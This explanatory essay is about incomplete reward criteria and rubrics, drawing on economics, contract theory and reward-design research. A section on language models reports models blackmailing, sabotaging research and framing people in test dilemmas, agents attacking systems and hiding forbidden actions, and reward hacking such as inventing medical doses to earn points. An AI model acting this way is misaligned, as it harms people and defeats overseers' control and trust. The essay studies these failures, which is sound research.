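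Some of this is ordinary forgetting, which a good list might have prevented. Eight of the nine were pleased to find that criteria suggested by a language model matched what they wanted, much as the students recognised their own aims on the master list. The change to the proper-noun rule is harder to interpret, because the participants may have realised that their rule was too strict or may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. In the second case, a developer who updates the criteria as graders change their minds would gradually write the model's usual faults into them.

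Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because a new model or prompt brings new kinds of output to react to. They compare graders to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. Their study can't establish that criteria would keep changing, since each participant spent at most 40 minutes on one small task. The stable weights in Zhang and colleagues' study don't necessarily count against this view, because the researchers in that study rated eight fixed qualities and couldn't add others.

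### What a better questionnaire can repair

Forgotten aims are the easiest to recover. Bond and colleagues recommend that each person write a list alone, then try to roughly double it, before seeing category headings or other people's lists. Early discussion would lead everyone towards the same few aims. A company could follow this procedure before writing a rubric, and should probably hold back its sample rubrics until the experts have finished their lists.

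In a questionnaire, an expert can both state weights for the criteria and choose between concrete answers, then revisit the cases where the two disagree. The expert has to resolve these cases because a choice may be a slip, and a stated weight may describe how the expert would like to choose rather than how they actually do.

If two aims are on a par, there is no exchange rate between them that a questionnaire could reveal. The developers have to decide on a rate, and different developers could reasonably choose different ones.

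People form some preferences only when they see outputs. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. A rubric might check that the column exists, that the sums are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. If one attempt uses formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, both get the same score, but only the first will update when the user edits the data. The missing criterion becomes obvious once someone sees the two attempts side by side.

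In one system, a language model compares attempts at a task and revises the rubric. The system's rubrics passed 29.5 per cent of wrong spreadsheets, against 42.6 per cent for rubrics that the same model wrote without seeing any attempts. The system also had information from a correct solution, so comparing attempts may not explain all of the improvement. In a narrower test of 27 tasks where attempts by three different models had led to a revision, the revised rubrics covered 48.6 per cent of the required fixes, up from 38.5 per cent. Revisions based on a single attempt brought no such gain.

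Other approaches have people or models respond to work instead of listing criteria in advance. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) extracts criteria from experts' comments on drafts. Refining the rubrics this way improved their coverage of a reference rubric in five of six fields, but also introduced slightly more unnecessary criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes criteria that emerged from comparing answers during training, such as avoiding needlessly long lists.

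Comparing outputs helps people notice an aim only if the outputs differ on it. Some revisions in Hasanbeig and colleagues' study made the rubric worse, for instance by accepting a mistake all three models had made. If every medical answer a doctor reads omits the same drug interaction, comparing the answers will not remind the doctor of it, but a checklist written beforehand might.

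## Why criteria that work for people can fail for an optimiser

Doctors often answer patients' questions under instructions no more complete than the medical rubric, yet hardly any would add a false sentence about alcohol. Employers leave most of what they want unsaid and usually get it anyway. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses a robot that earns reward for each box it carries across a room. The robot learned its route when the room was empty. When a vase of water later stands in its path, it knocks the vase over because its reward takes no account of vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if their contract didn't mention it.

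At least four differences could explain this:

- People fill gaps from shared norms. The worker knows that customers do not want their vases broken.
- People settle for good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. A worker who has earned a decent day's pay may not care about saving two seconds per box.
- People consider few options. The worker thinks of two or three ordinary routes, while a training run may try millions, including some that would never occur to a person.
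- People ask when in doubt. If the vase blocks the only route, the worker can find the customer and ask where to put it.

People who settle for a good enough result or consider few options apply little optimisation pressure. Someone running the feed by hand might raise revenue a little and stop long before diversity reached zero, even if they never thought about diversity. Norms and questions help in a different way, by adding information that the instructions lack.

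If incomplete instructions work because of these habits, the same instructions should fail when people lose the habits or have a reason to drop them.

### Workers who follow the reward

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes clerks who paid surgical claims at a large American insurance company. The company judged their accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained loudly about underpayments but usually kept quiet about overpayments. Often a clerk could not tell from the doctor's form which of two operations the patient had had. Writing to ask would have taken time, and the company also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

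The clerks did fill the gap in their criteria with a shared norm, but the norm was the office's own and suited the office's measures. They could have asked when in doubt, but the company had given them reasons not to. So neither relying on shared norms nor asking when in doubt protects an employer whose other targets discourage that habit.

Employees' willingness to settle for good enough did not help this company much either. It gave a 5 per cent raise to at most two "outstanding" people in each section, 4 per cent to nearly everyone else and 3 per cent to those guilty of gross negligence. Many clerks did not think the extra 1 per cent was worth the effort. People who barely respond to a reward will not push a bad measure to extremes, but they also will not work hard when the measure is good.

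The clerks responded more to the attendance rule. A clerk lost the whole raise after three absences in six months, but the company counted each period off as one absence, however long it lasted. A clerk who was off sick for the second time could therefore avoid a third absence by staying at home until the first was more than six months old. Staff with at least 20 years' service got 90 per cent of their salary, tax-free, while off sick, and Kerr hints that some of them took advantage of this. People can evidently search for unusual options when the reward is large enough.

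Kerr chose his cases to make a point, and some of them are weaker evidence than they appear. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent. Of 598 such proceedings in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr gives no figures from a county that paid a flat fee, so it is unclear whether the higher fee influenced the verdicts. Perhaps most people who reach such a hearing are incapacitated.

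Kerr also grants that some employees do good work that nobody rewards, though he thinks the employer is then just lucky. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so rewarding one while hoping for the other can be sensible. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises accounting research after Kerr for treating measurement and bonuses as enough to get the desired behaviour and neglecting the other ways companies influence their staff.

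Kerr says universities reward professors almost entirely for research, yet many professors still prepare their lectures because they like teaching or would be embarrassed to do it badly. An AI system that has learned only from its score lacks these other influences, so only the score could lead it to teach well.

### Why a bonus can make work worse

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In one example, a homeowner who hires a builder to renovate a house can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether they are courteous, careful with details or helpful with advice.

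The model has two important assumptions. The first is that the builder does not mind working up to a certain number of hours but finds any further hours a burden. The second is that an hour of work takes the same effort whichever part of the job the builder spends it on.

Suppose the builder is happy to work 40 hours, and the value of the job to the homeowner is

value = √(hours spent on care × hours spent on speed).

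If the homeowner pays a fixed wage, the builder works 40 hours and has no preference about how to divide them, so the homeowner can ask for 20 hours each on speed and care. The job is then worth 20. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, only hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the builder moves every hour to speed and may work 45 hours instead of 40. The job is then worth nothing, because the builder spends no time on care.

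Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in a model where some care is essential, a fixed wage beats every contract that adds a bonus or penalty, however small, in proportion to measured performance.

The result is so extreme because the builder can swap hours between the two tasks at no cost. Their more general formula allows for partial swaps. If the measure is exact, or the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

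B₁ − s × B₂.

Here B₁ is the value of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and s is the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one.

Suppose a school pays a teacher a bonus based on pupils' results in a test of basic skills. An extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 and an hour on creative thinking is worth 16, but each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from creative thinking. That lost half hour is worth 8, so the best bonus is 10 − 8 = 2. If an hour on creative thinking were worth 24, the same calculation would give 10 − 12 = −2. A penalty for good test results would only encourage teachers to lower them, so the school should pay no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching basic skills made creative thinking easier to teach, the best bonus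 would be more than 10.

Real contracts fit this pattern fairly well. Builders' contracts with homeowners seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do, and commercial buyers find it easier to specify and check quality. But Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that the difference may also arise because homeowners keep changing their plans, which would cancel a deadline anyway.

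Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. Engineers can reliably reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for letting other drivers merge. They may therefore have to reward speed less than they could, so that the weaker signal about cooperation still affects how the car drives.

The fixed wage has no good equivalent in reinforcement learning. It works because the builder is willing to work 40 hours for their own reasons and follows the homeowner's wishes when they have nothing to gain by doing otherwise. A system learns nothing from a reward that gives every policy the same score. Weakening the reward for one task protects another task only if something else, such as a second reward or earlier training, supports that other task.

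### The terms nobody writes down

A complete contract would have a term for every action in every circumstance, which would align the worker with the employer perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that scholars have long regarded such contracts as routinely impossible to write. The parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify every fact. Sometimes the parties also prefer to leave a question open until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts to these reasons in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are normal and largely unavoidable.

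Even a contract that looks complete usually leaves out some terms. A buyer might promise a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. Neither side means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. If they end up in court, a judge can supply the missing terms.

Something similar protects the vase. The customer could charge the worker for the damage, the employer could dismiss the worker, and the worker might feel ashamed. Everyone can foresee these consequences when they sign, so the contract in effect covers damage to the vase.

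Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think giving the robot a list of norms would not solve the problem, because the list would be as hard to complete as the contract. In one of their variations, the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, and nobody cares about a broken vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to work out how a particular community would judge an action in the circumstances.

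The comparison with contracts fails on enforcement. A worker who breaks a vase while moving boxes loses money or friends, whereas a robot that maximises the number of boxes it moves loses nothing when its owner gets sued. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that these outside penalties seem difficult to apply to AI. They suggest imitating guilt instead. The system would mark down any action that it predicts people would judge wrongful.

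That could help a lot, but it makes the prediction part of the stated criteria. The predictor will make mistakes, and a system under strong optimisation pressure may find wrong actions that the predictor accepts. Clever people also find new tricks to get around the law, but a judge can examine a trick after the event and rule against it. Ruling afterwards is adequate when the damage is a broken vase, but much less so when nobody can undo the damage.

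### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A gardener told to keep off the grass knows that this doesn't make it fine to drive the mower through a pond, because the person who gave the order probably wasn't thinking about ponds. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a mathematical version of this reasoning for robots. The robot treats its stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and as good evidence only for the situations the designer had in mind.

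The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they expect the robot to operate:

probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × V).

V is the true value to the designer of the behaviour that the reward produces in the expected situations, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses the reward it was given to infer what aims the designer might have had.

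Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 points for reaching a target, −1 for each square of dirt on the way and −2 for each square of grass. The designer has in mind a map with two routes, one across five squares of dirt and the other across three squares of grass. The dirt route scores 5 and the grass route scores 4, so the robot takes the dirt route.

Could the designer really be indifferent between grass and dirt? If a grass square truly cost only 1, the grass route would be worth 7, and the designer would probably have written a reward that led the robot over it. With β = 1, and a choice between this reward and one that leads over the grass, the chance of writing this one is

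- e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴), or about 73 per cent, if grass truly costs 2;
- e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁷), or about 12 per cent, if grass truly costs 1.

The stated reward therefore favours the view that grass matters by about six to one.

Now the robot arrives on a new map with lava, which the designer never considered because the original map had none. The stated reward has no term for lava, so in effect it gives each lava square 0 points. But the designer would have been equally likely to write this reward whether lava was wonderful, harmless or disastrous. On the new map, a short route crosses one square of dirt and three of lava, and a long one crosses six squares of dirt.

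| True value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −6 | 4 |
| 0 | 9 | 4 |
| +5 | 24 | 4 |
| Average of the three | 9 | 4 |
| Worst of the three | −6 | 4 |

A robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava. A robot that averages over the three possibilities does the same, because the good and bad ones cancel out in this example. Accounting for uncertainty makes no difference unless the robot is also cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long route around the lava.

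They tested this in simulated grids, with lava on 5 per cent of the squares in the new maps. The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal ones, even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. For the literal robots, this was because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robots had to reason from behaviour planned with the classifier's labels, which no simple weighting of the raw numbers exactly reproduces. That made it harder to infer which rewards were possible and how uncertain to be about them.

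The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good. If the strange squares had been a moving walkway worth +5 each, it would still have gone the long way around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better for an uncertain robot to ask the designer, as the worker would. The method also needs the true aims, or something close to them, to be among the possibilities the robot considers. For example, the robot can't consider that lava might be worse than grass if it has no way to represent the difference between them.

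The method doesn't help when the designer forgets an aim that already matters in a familiar place. If the original map had flowerbeds and the designer forgot to penalise driving over them, the robot would treat the omission as evidence that flowerbeds don't matter. This inference assumes the designer would have noticed the damage, but people often overlook even aims they later rank among their most important.

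### Language models that already know the norms

In 2018, building a machine that could read a community's norms was a proposal for future research. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including a lot about damage, promises and manners. Most could explain why the worker walks around the vase and when it would be right not to. One could therefore argue that developers no longer need complete criteria, because they can write roughly what they want and rely on the model to fill in the rest, as employers do with workers.

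Developers now partly rely on models to judge what people intend. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not mean literal obedience by this. The model should work out what people want and value, and use judgement where its understanding is incomplete. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may take into account that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets the person correct it. Under the new version, the model should also follow relevant social norms.

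In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the spec's longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. Under the spec, the model should check with people when they might not endorse their request on reflection, and ask for clarification when it needs to. So OpenAI is trying to give its models two of the worker's four habits, filling gaps from norms and asking when in doubt.

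Mowshowitz makes two criticisms of the Spec that bear on omitted aims. Users can now override the instruction to control side effects and tell people about them, which they could not do before. He also thinks many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they do not teach a model what to do in a hard case. He sees the Spec as still a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on character and virtue. A document built around character leaves more to the model's judgement, so more depends on whether training produces the character it describes.

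### Knowing the aims and serving them

A model can know what its developers want without acting on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic put models into fictional dilemmas in which they could pursue their assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22 per cent of cases on average. Some models wrote that using a man's affair as leverage might count as blackmail, then did it anyway because their goal seemed more important.

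The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI system resisted a similar temptation. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, it fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 per cent.

Training on a much smaller and quite different set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same result. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted this advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting step, the rate of bad behaviour after training was 19 per cent. The model could evidently already give good advice about dilemmas when given the constitution, yet before this training it behaved badly in more than a fifth of the dilemmas it faced itself. The training brought its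 behaviour closer to the advice it could already give.

This is encouraging for the view that models can fill gaps, since the advice did not cover the test situations. In other experiments, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that could recall the constitution better also tended to behave better, so they had not merely memorised it. But their answers about what Claude believes differed somewhat from their answers about what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

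Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen this too. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and it hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which learned from the broader material. Teaching reasons seems to work better than teaching cases, but it has not solved the problem, since Lindsey's assessment came seven months later.

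Lindsey also mentions attacks by AI systems on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A cover-up suggests that the system had some idea that the action was forbidden. But this is hard to confirm from the outside, and Lindsey says investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that during testing, an autonomous OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

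These incidents, and those in which models called their plan blackmail and still carried it out, suggest that a model's knowledge of norms does not reliably control its actions. They do not show that incomplete criteria caused the behaviour, because training that failed to carry over to new situations could also have caused it. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to gaps in training of this kind, since nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour was ordinary chat, without tools to act with.

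When criteria are incomplete, the difference between the model and the procedure that trains it matters most. The model may have learned many norms, but the training procedure uses only the score. It keeps optimising after a person would have accepted the result as good enough, compares far more attempts than a person would consider, and has no way to check what the developers meant. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward in training tasks that encourage hacking, and they say developers still need ways to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

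So a model's own norms can fill some gaps better than others. Under the medical rubric's original criteria, the false sentence about alcohol earns nothing. If a model starts out truthful, training gives it no reason to add the sentence, and the gap may do no harm. The dose criterion is more dangerous, because a model that doesn't know the dose can gain 3 points by inventing one if the verifier checks only that the answer contains a dose. Training will then make invented doses more common, even if the model would say, when asked, that no doctor wants them. Like the builder with a bonus for speed, the model does the unmeasured part of the job until the reward favours something else.

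## Checking a reward function or formal specification before training

A reward function is a formula, so developers can calculate its score for outcomes that no system has produced yet. They can imagine a few outcomes, score each one and check whether the outcomes they prefer score higher. This takes minutes, while a training run can take days.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks based on this idea and applies them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars.

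| Check | What it detects | What it can reveal about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Payments for a way of driving instead of a result | Criteria that nobody wants for their own sake |
| Preference order | Two outcomes that the reward ranks in the opposite order from people | A missing aim or a wrong weight |
| Indifference point | How much risk the reward accepts | A wrong weight |
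| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward pays for | A missing aim, but only after training |
| Missing attributes | Results that matter but have no term in the formula | A missing aim |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same result | Double counting, which distorts the weights |
| Trial and error | A reward tuned until one system behaved well | Nothing directly |
| Incomplete description | Details of the task that the designers never wrote down | Nothing directly |

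Failing a check in the top half of the table means the reward has a fault, while failing one in the bottom half is a warning. Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues could test failed the checks on shaping, preference order and indifference points.

Only the check for missing attributes directly tests whether the formula leaves out any aims. A developer compares the formula with a list of everything that matters about a drive. Knox and colleagues suggest progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. A reward based only on progress and collisions gives a smooth ride and a jerky one the same score. Miles per collision, a common measure of self-driving safety, also leaves out the smoothness of the ride.

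The check covers only the aims on the list, and people who list their aims unaided tend to miss several that they care about. Passengers, regulators and nearby residents would also write different lists.

### Rewarding results instead of ways of driving

In 13 of the 19 papers, part of the reward was for driving in a certain way, such as staying near the centre of the lane, keeping away from other cars or steering straight. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. It is tempting because most of the value of a drive comes from arriving, and a system that has barely learned to drive seldom does.

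These shaping rewards are only rules of thumb. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one of the papers, simulated racing cars failed to find the best line around the track, partly because the reward function favored staying in the middle. The harm from adding a criterion through shaping is similar to the harm from omitting one, since the system can give up something people want for something they don't.

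A developer can safely reward a car for progress along a route by assigning a number to every position. The car gains points for moving to a position with a higher number and loses the same amount for moving back. If three points on the route have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, going from 1 to 3 gains two points and returning loses two, so driving in a circle gains nothing. With discounting, the formula needs a small adjustment. The boat in CoastRunners could gain points by circling because the game awarded points for each target and never took them back.

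*Potential-based shaping* leaves the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the papers that used shaping. None separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policies.

### How many crashes a reward allows

The simplest test of preference order compares two outcomes: a car drives halfway to its destination and crashes, or it stays parked. Nearly everyone would rather it stayed parked, but seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test this way gave the crash a higher score.

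A reward function can score a trip that ends in a crash above staying parked, even if it includes a penalty for crashing. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points in a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip, it scores 5 − 3 = 2, while a parked car scores 0.

A reward function can also rank outcomes correctly and still permit far too much risk. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a good drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. If a car crashes on one drive in six, it earns 50 points on the other five and loses 50 in the crash, so its average is 0, the same as for staying parked. Driving therefore scores higher on average than parking as long as fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash.

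That rate is the reward's *indifference point*. In general, it is the success rate p at which

score for staying parked = p × score for a good drive + (1 − p) × score for a crash.

Here p is 5/6. If every trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers five full trips and half of another for each crash, or 55 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine reward functions and compared the results with American accident statistics. Even under the strictest, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Real-world standards apply to all but one of the nine, which came from a racing video game.

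A system that is still learning crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Some researchers might defend a small penalty for this reason, but Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. That value may be very large. In the example above, the penalty would have to be about a million points for the reward function to rule out any car that crashed more than once in 100,000 drives.

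A developer who only confirmed that collisions were on the list would not notice that the penalty was too small.

### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

These comparisons tell a developer that a reward is wrong but not how wrong. Muslimani and colleagues propose a number for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks several outcomes, the developer ranks the same outcomes by their reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

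coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1, when the rankings are opposite, to 1, when they are the same.

The outcomes can include gambles. For example, a fourth outcome, added to the three from before, could be a car with a 90 per cent chance of a good drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash. Its average score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

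| Outcome | Score | Rank by score | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 per cent good drive, 10 per cent crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four outcomes form six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient can be perfect even when the weights are wrong. If a crash scored −100, the gamble would be worth −1 and the two rankings would be identical, giving a coefficient of 1. But the reward would still rank driving above parking as long as fewer than one drive in 11 ended in a crash. To discover this, the developer would need to add gambles with a much smaller chance of a crash.

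The coefficient can expose a missing aim if the ranking includes outcomes that differ on that aim. Suppose the person adds a jerky drive that reaches its destination and ranks it just below the good drive. A reward with no term for comfort gives both drives 10 points, and the tie reveals the omission. However, with the original crash penalty of −50, the coefficient rises from 0.67 to 0.74 because the rankings agree on the other three new pairs. A developer should therefore check the individual pairs as well as the coefficient.

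Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. They used a game on a four-by-four grid in which a character has to find food and water and spend as little time hungry as possible. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw a ranking of 12 attempts at the game, then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions fitted the ranking better. They picked the one that trained better players 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. They found the work less demanding when they had the coefficient.

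The study was small, and the task was unusually tidy. The ranking came from the same formula the researchers used to judge the trained players, so it had none of the gaps and inconsistencies of an expert's opinions. The participants also chose between finished rewards rather than writing their own.

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. The researchers then trained systems on the resulting rewards. The systems touched down on the pad in 63 per cent of trials when the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20 per cent when the designer had not.

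Only five people worked without the coefficient. The average and spread of their results imply that one wrote a reward that worked nearly every time and the other four wrote rewards that hardly worked. If one more person had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled. The researchers also assumed that the eight features were enough to express the task. The study is therefore evidence that the coefficient helps people find weights, but it did not test whether the coefficient helps them find missing criteria.

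The number of comparisons the method needs seems to depend on the task. In the grid game, 12 ranked attempts gave nearly the same results as 1,200. The racing game Gran Turismo needed more. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), one AI model wrote reward functions and another judged the driving of the trained cars. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict the judge's preferences comfortably better than chance. The researchers used far fewer when they screened rewards with it, and they doubt that the screening helped much.

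### Comparing a reward with the true one

If developers already had a correct reward function, they could compare a new one with it directly. Researchers do this to test methods of learning rewards from human data. They choose a true reward, apply the method to examples based on it, and see how close the learned reward is to the true one.

Training a system on a learned reward and watching its behavior can fail to reveal errors in that reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user likes place A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained system goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the place the user likes least. Comparing the learned reward directly with the user's true reward would have revealed the error before A became unreachable.

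Subtracting one reward's numbers from the other's does not work either, because rescaling and potential-based shaping change the numbers but not the best policies. Gleave and colleagues therefore first remove any such shaping. They then calculate the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a broad sample of possible steps, and define the distance as

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.22.

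A small distance between the learned reward and the intended one limits how much a developer can lose by training on the learned reward, if the sample covers the steps the best policies would take. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise this guarantee in *STARC* because it applies only to the best policies, and real training usually stops short of those. They construct distances that set both an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss from any amount of optimisation. Unlike the earlier distance, theirs require knowledge of how the environment responds to each action.

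Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that developers hardly ever have the true reward outside such experiments. They suggest that developers could instead learn several rewards by different methods and see which ones agree, since a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. But agreement is weak evidence that nothing was left out. If every method learns from the same raters, and none of them saw a jerky drive, all the rewards may ignore comfort.

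### A short exam with the right questions

A developer who only wants to know whether a reward leads to acceptable behaviour doesn't need to measure the distance between two rewards. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares its approach to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen questions determine whether someone passes.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In one example, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal. The goal adds 50 points, each ordinary square subtracts 1 and each water square subtracts 50. For every square, the tester works out the best move and compares it with each worse one. Each comparison rules out the sets of weights that would favour the worse move. Most of the comparisons are redundant, so the tester discards them.

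The two remaining questions for the island are whether the robot's reward ranks reaching the goal above wandering over more ordinary squares, and whether it ranks ordinary squares above water. If the answer to both is yes for a reward made from these three features, a robot that always picks the best move according to that reward will take a best route from every square. The tester can reuse the same questions for every robot.

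The method also worked in a driving simulator when a computer program, rather than a person, supplied the preferences. Brown and colleagues collected 100 of these preferences and reduced them to a test of six questions that classified every reward in the trial correctly. With preferences from real people, a pilot test was right 72 per cent of the time.

Both the questions and the guarantee depend on knowing the features. Suppose some of the ordinary squares contain birds' nests that the island's owner would hate the robot to crush. If nobody has defined a feature for nests, the test has no question about them, and a reward that sends the robot over them passes.

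Brown and colleagues point out that features can be very complex, and that a neural network can learn them from data. Other methods let a robot detect when its features cannot explain a person's choices and request a new feature. These methods would help if the robot saw its owner choose a longer route to avoid a nest, but not if they never came across a nest.

### Deriving the terms from people's objectives

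The procedure in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts earlier, with the choice of features. It is meant for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning.

The designer lists every objective of the task and works out why each one matters. In a driving task, for example, avoiding tolls matters because it saves money, so the designer replaces it with "minimise cost". The designer repeats this until the remaining objectives matter for their own sake, which should also remove rewards for ways of driving that are only means to an end. The designer then chooses something measurable to represent each objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

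The list of measurements is usually longer than necessary. To shorten it, the designer draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set that covers the rest. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.

Finally, the designer chooses between pairs of imaginary trips, and each choice rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose only time and comfort matter, and their weights add up to 1. The weight on time then lies between 0 and 1, and if each choice halves the remaining range, ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

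The procedure addresses several of the faults that Knox and colleagues found in the 19 papers, but Shi and Knox have not tried it on anyone, and parts of it look easy to get wrong. It starts with an exhaustive list, which people find hard to produce. A careless answer about two trips could permanently rule out the right weights. The measurements can also introduce new gaps. In the paper's example, sudden acceleration is used to detect collisions, but a car that knocks over a cyclist at low speed may barely change speed.

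### Software specifications that reject wrong outputs

Completeness is much easier to test for some computer programs. A *formal specification* states what a program must do in a language that a computer can check. The programming language Dafny, for example, has a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification.

A proof that a program meets its specification can succeed even if the specification is almost empty, because every program meets a specification that allows any output. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two properties. A specification is *sound* if it allows everything the program does, and *complete* if it allows nothing else. Dafny's verifier checks only for soundness.

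Huang and colleagues score a specification's completeness by the share of deliberately wrong outputs it rejects. A language model generates inputs, and the researchers run the program on them to get the correct outputs. The language model then generates wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept.

One example is a program that finds the largest number in a list, or returns −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification requires only that the result for a non-empty list be at least as large as every number in it. A stronger one also requires that result to be in the list.

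| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

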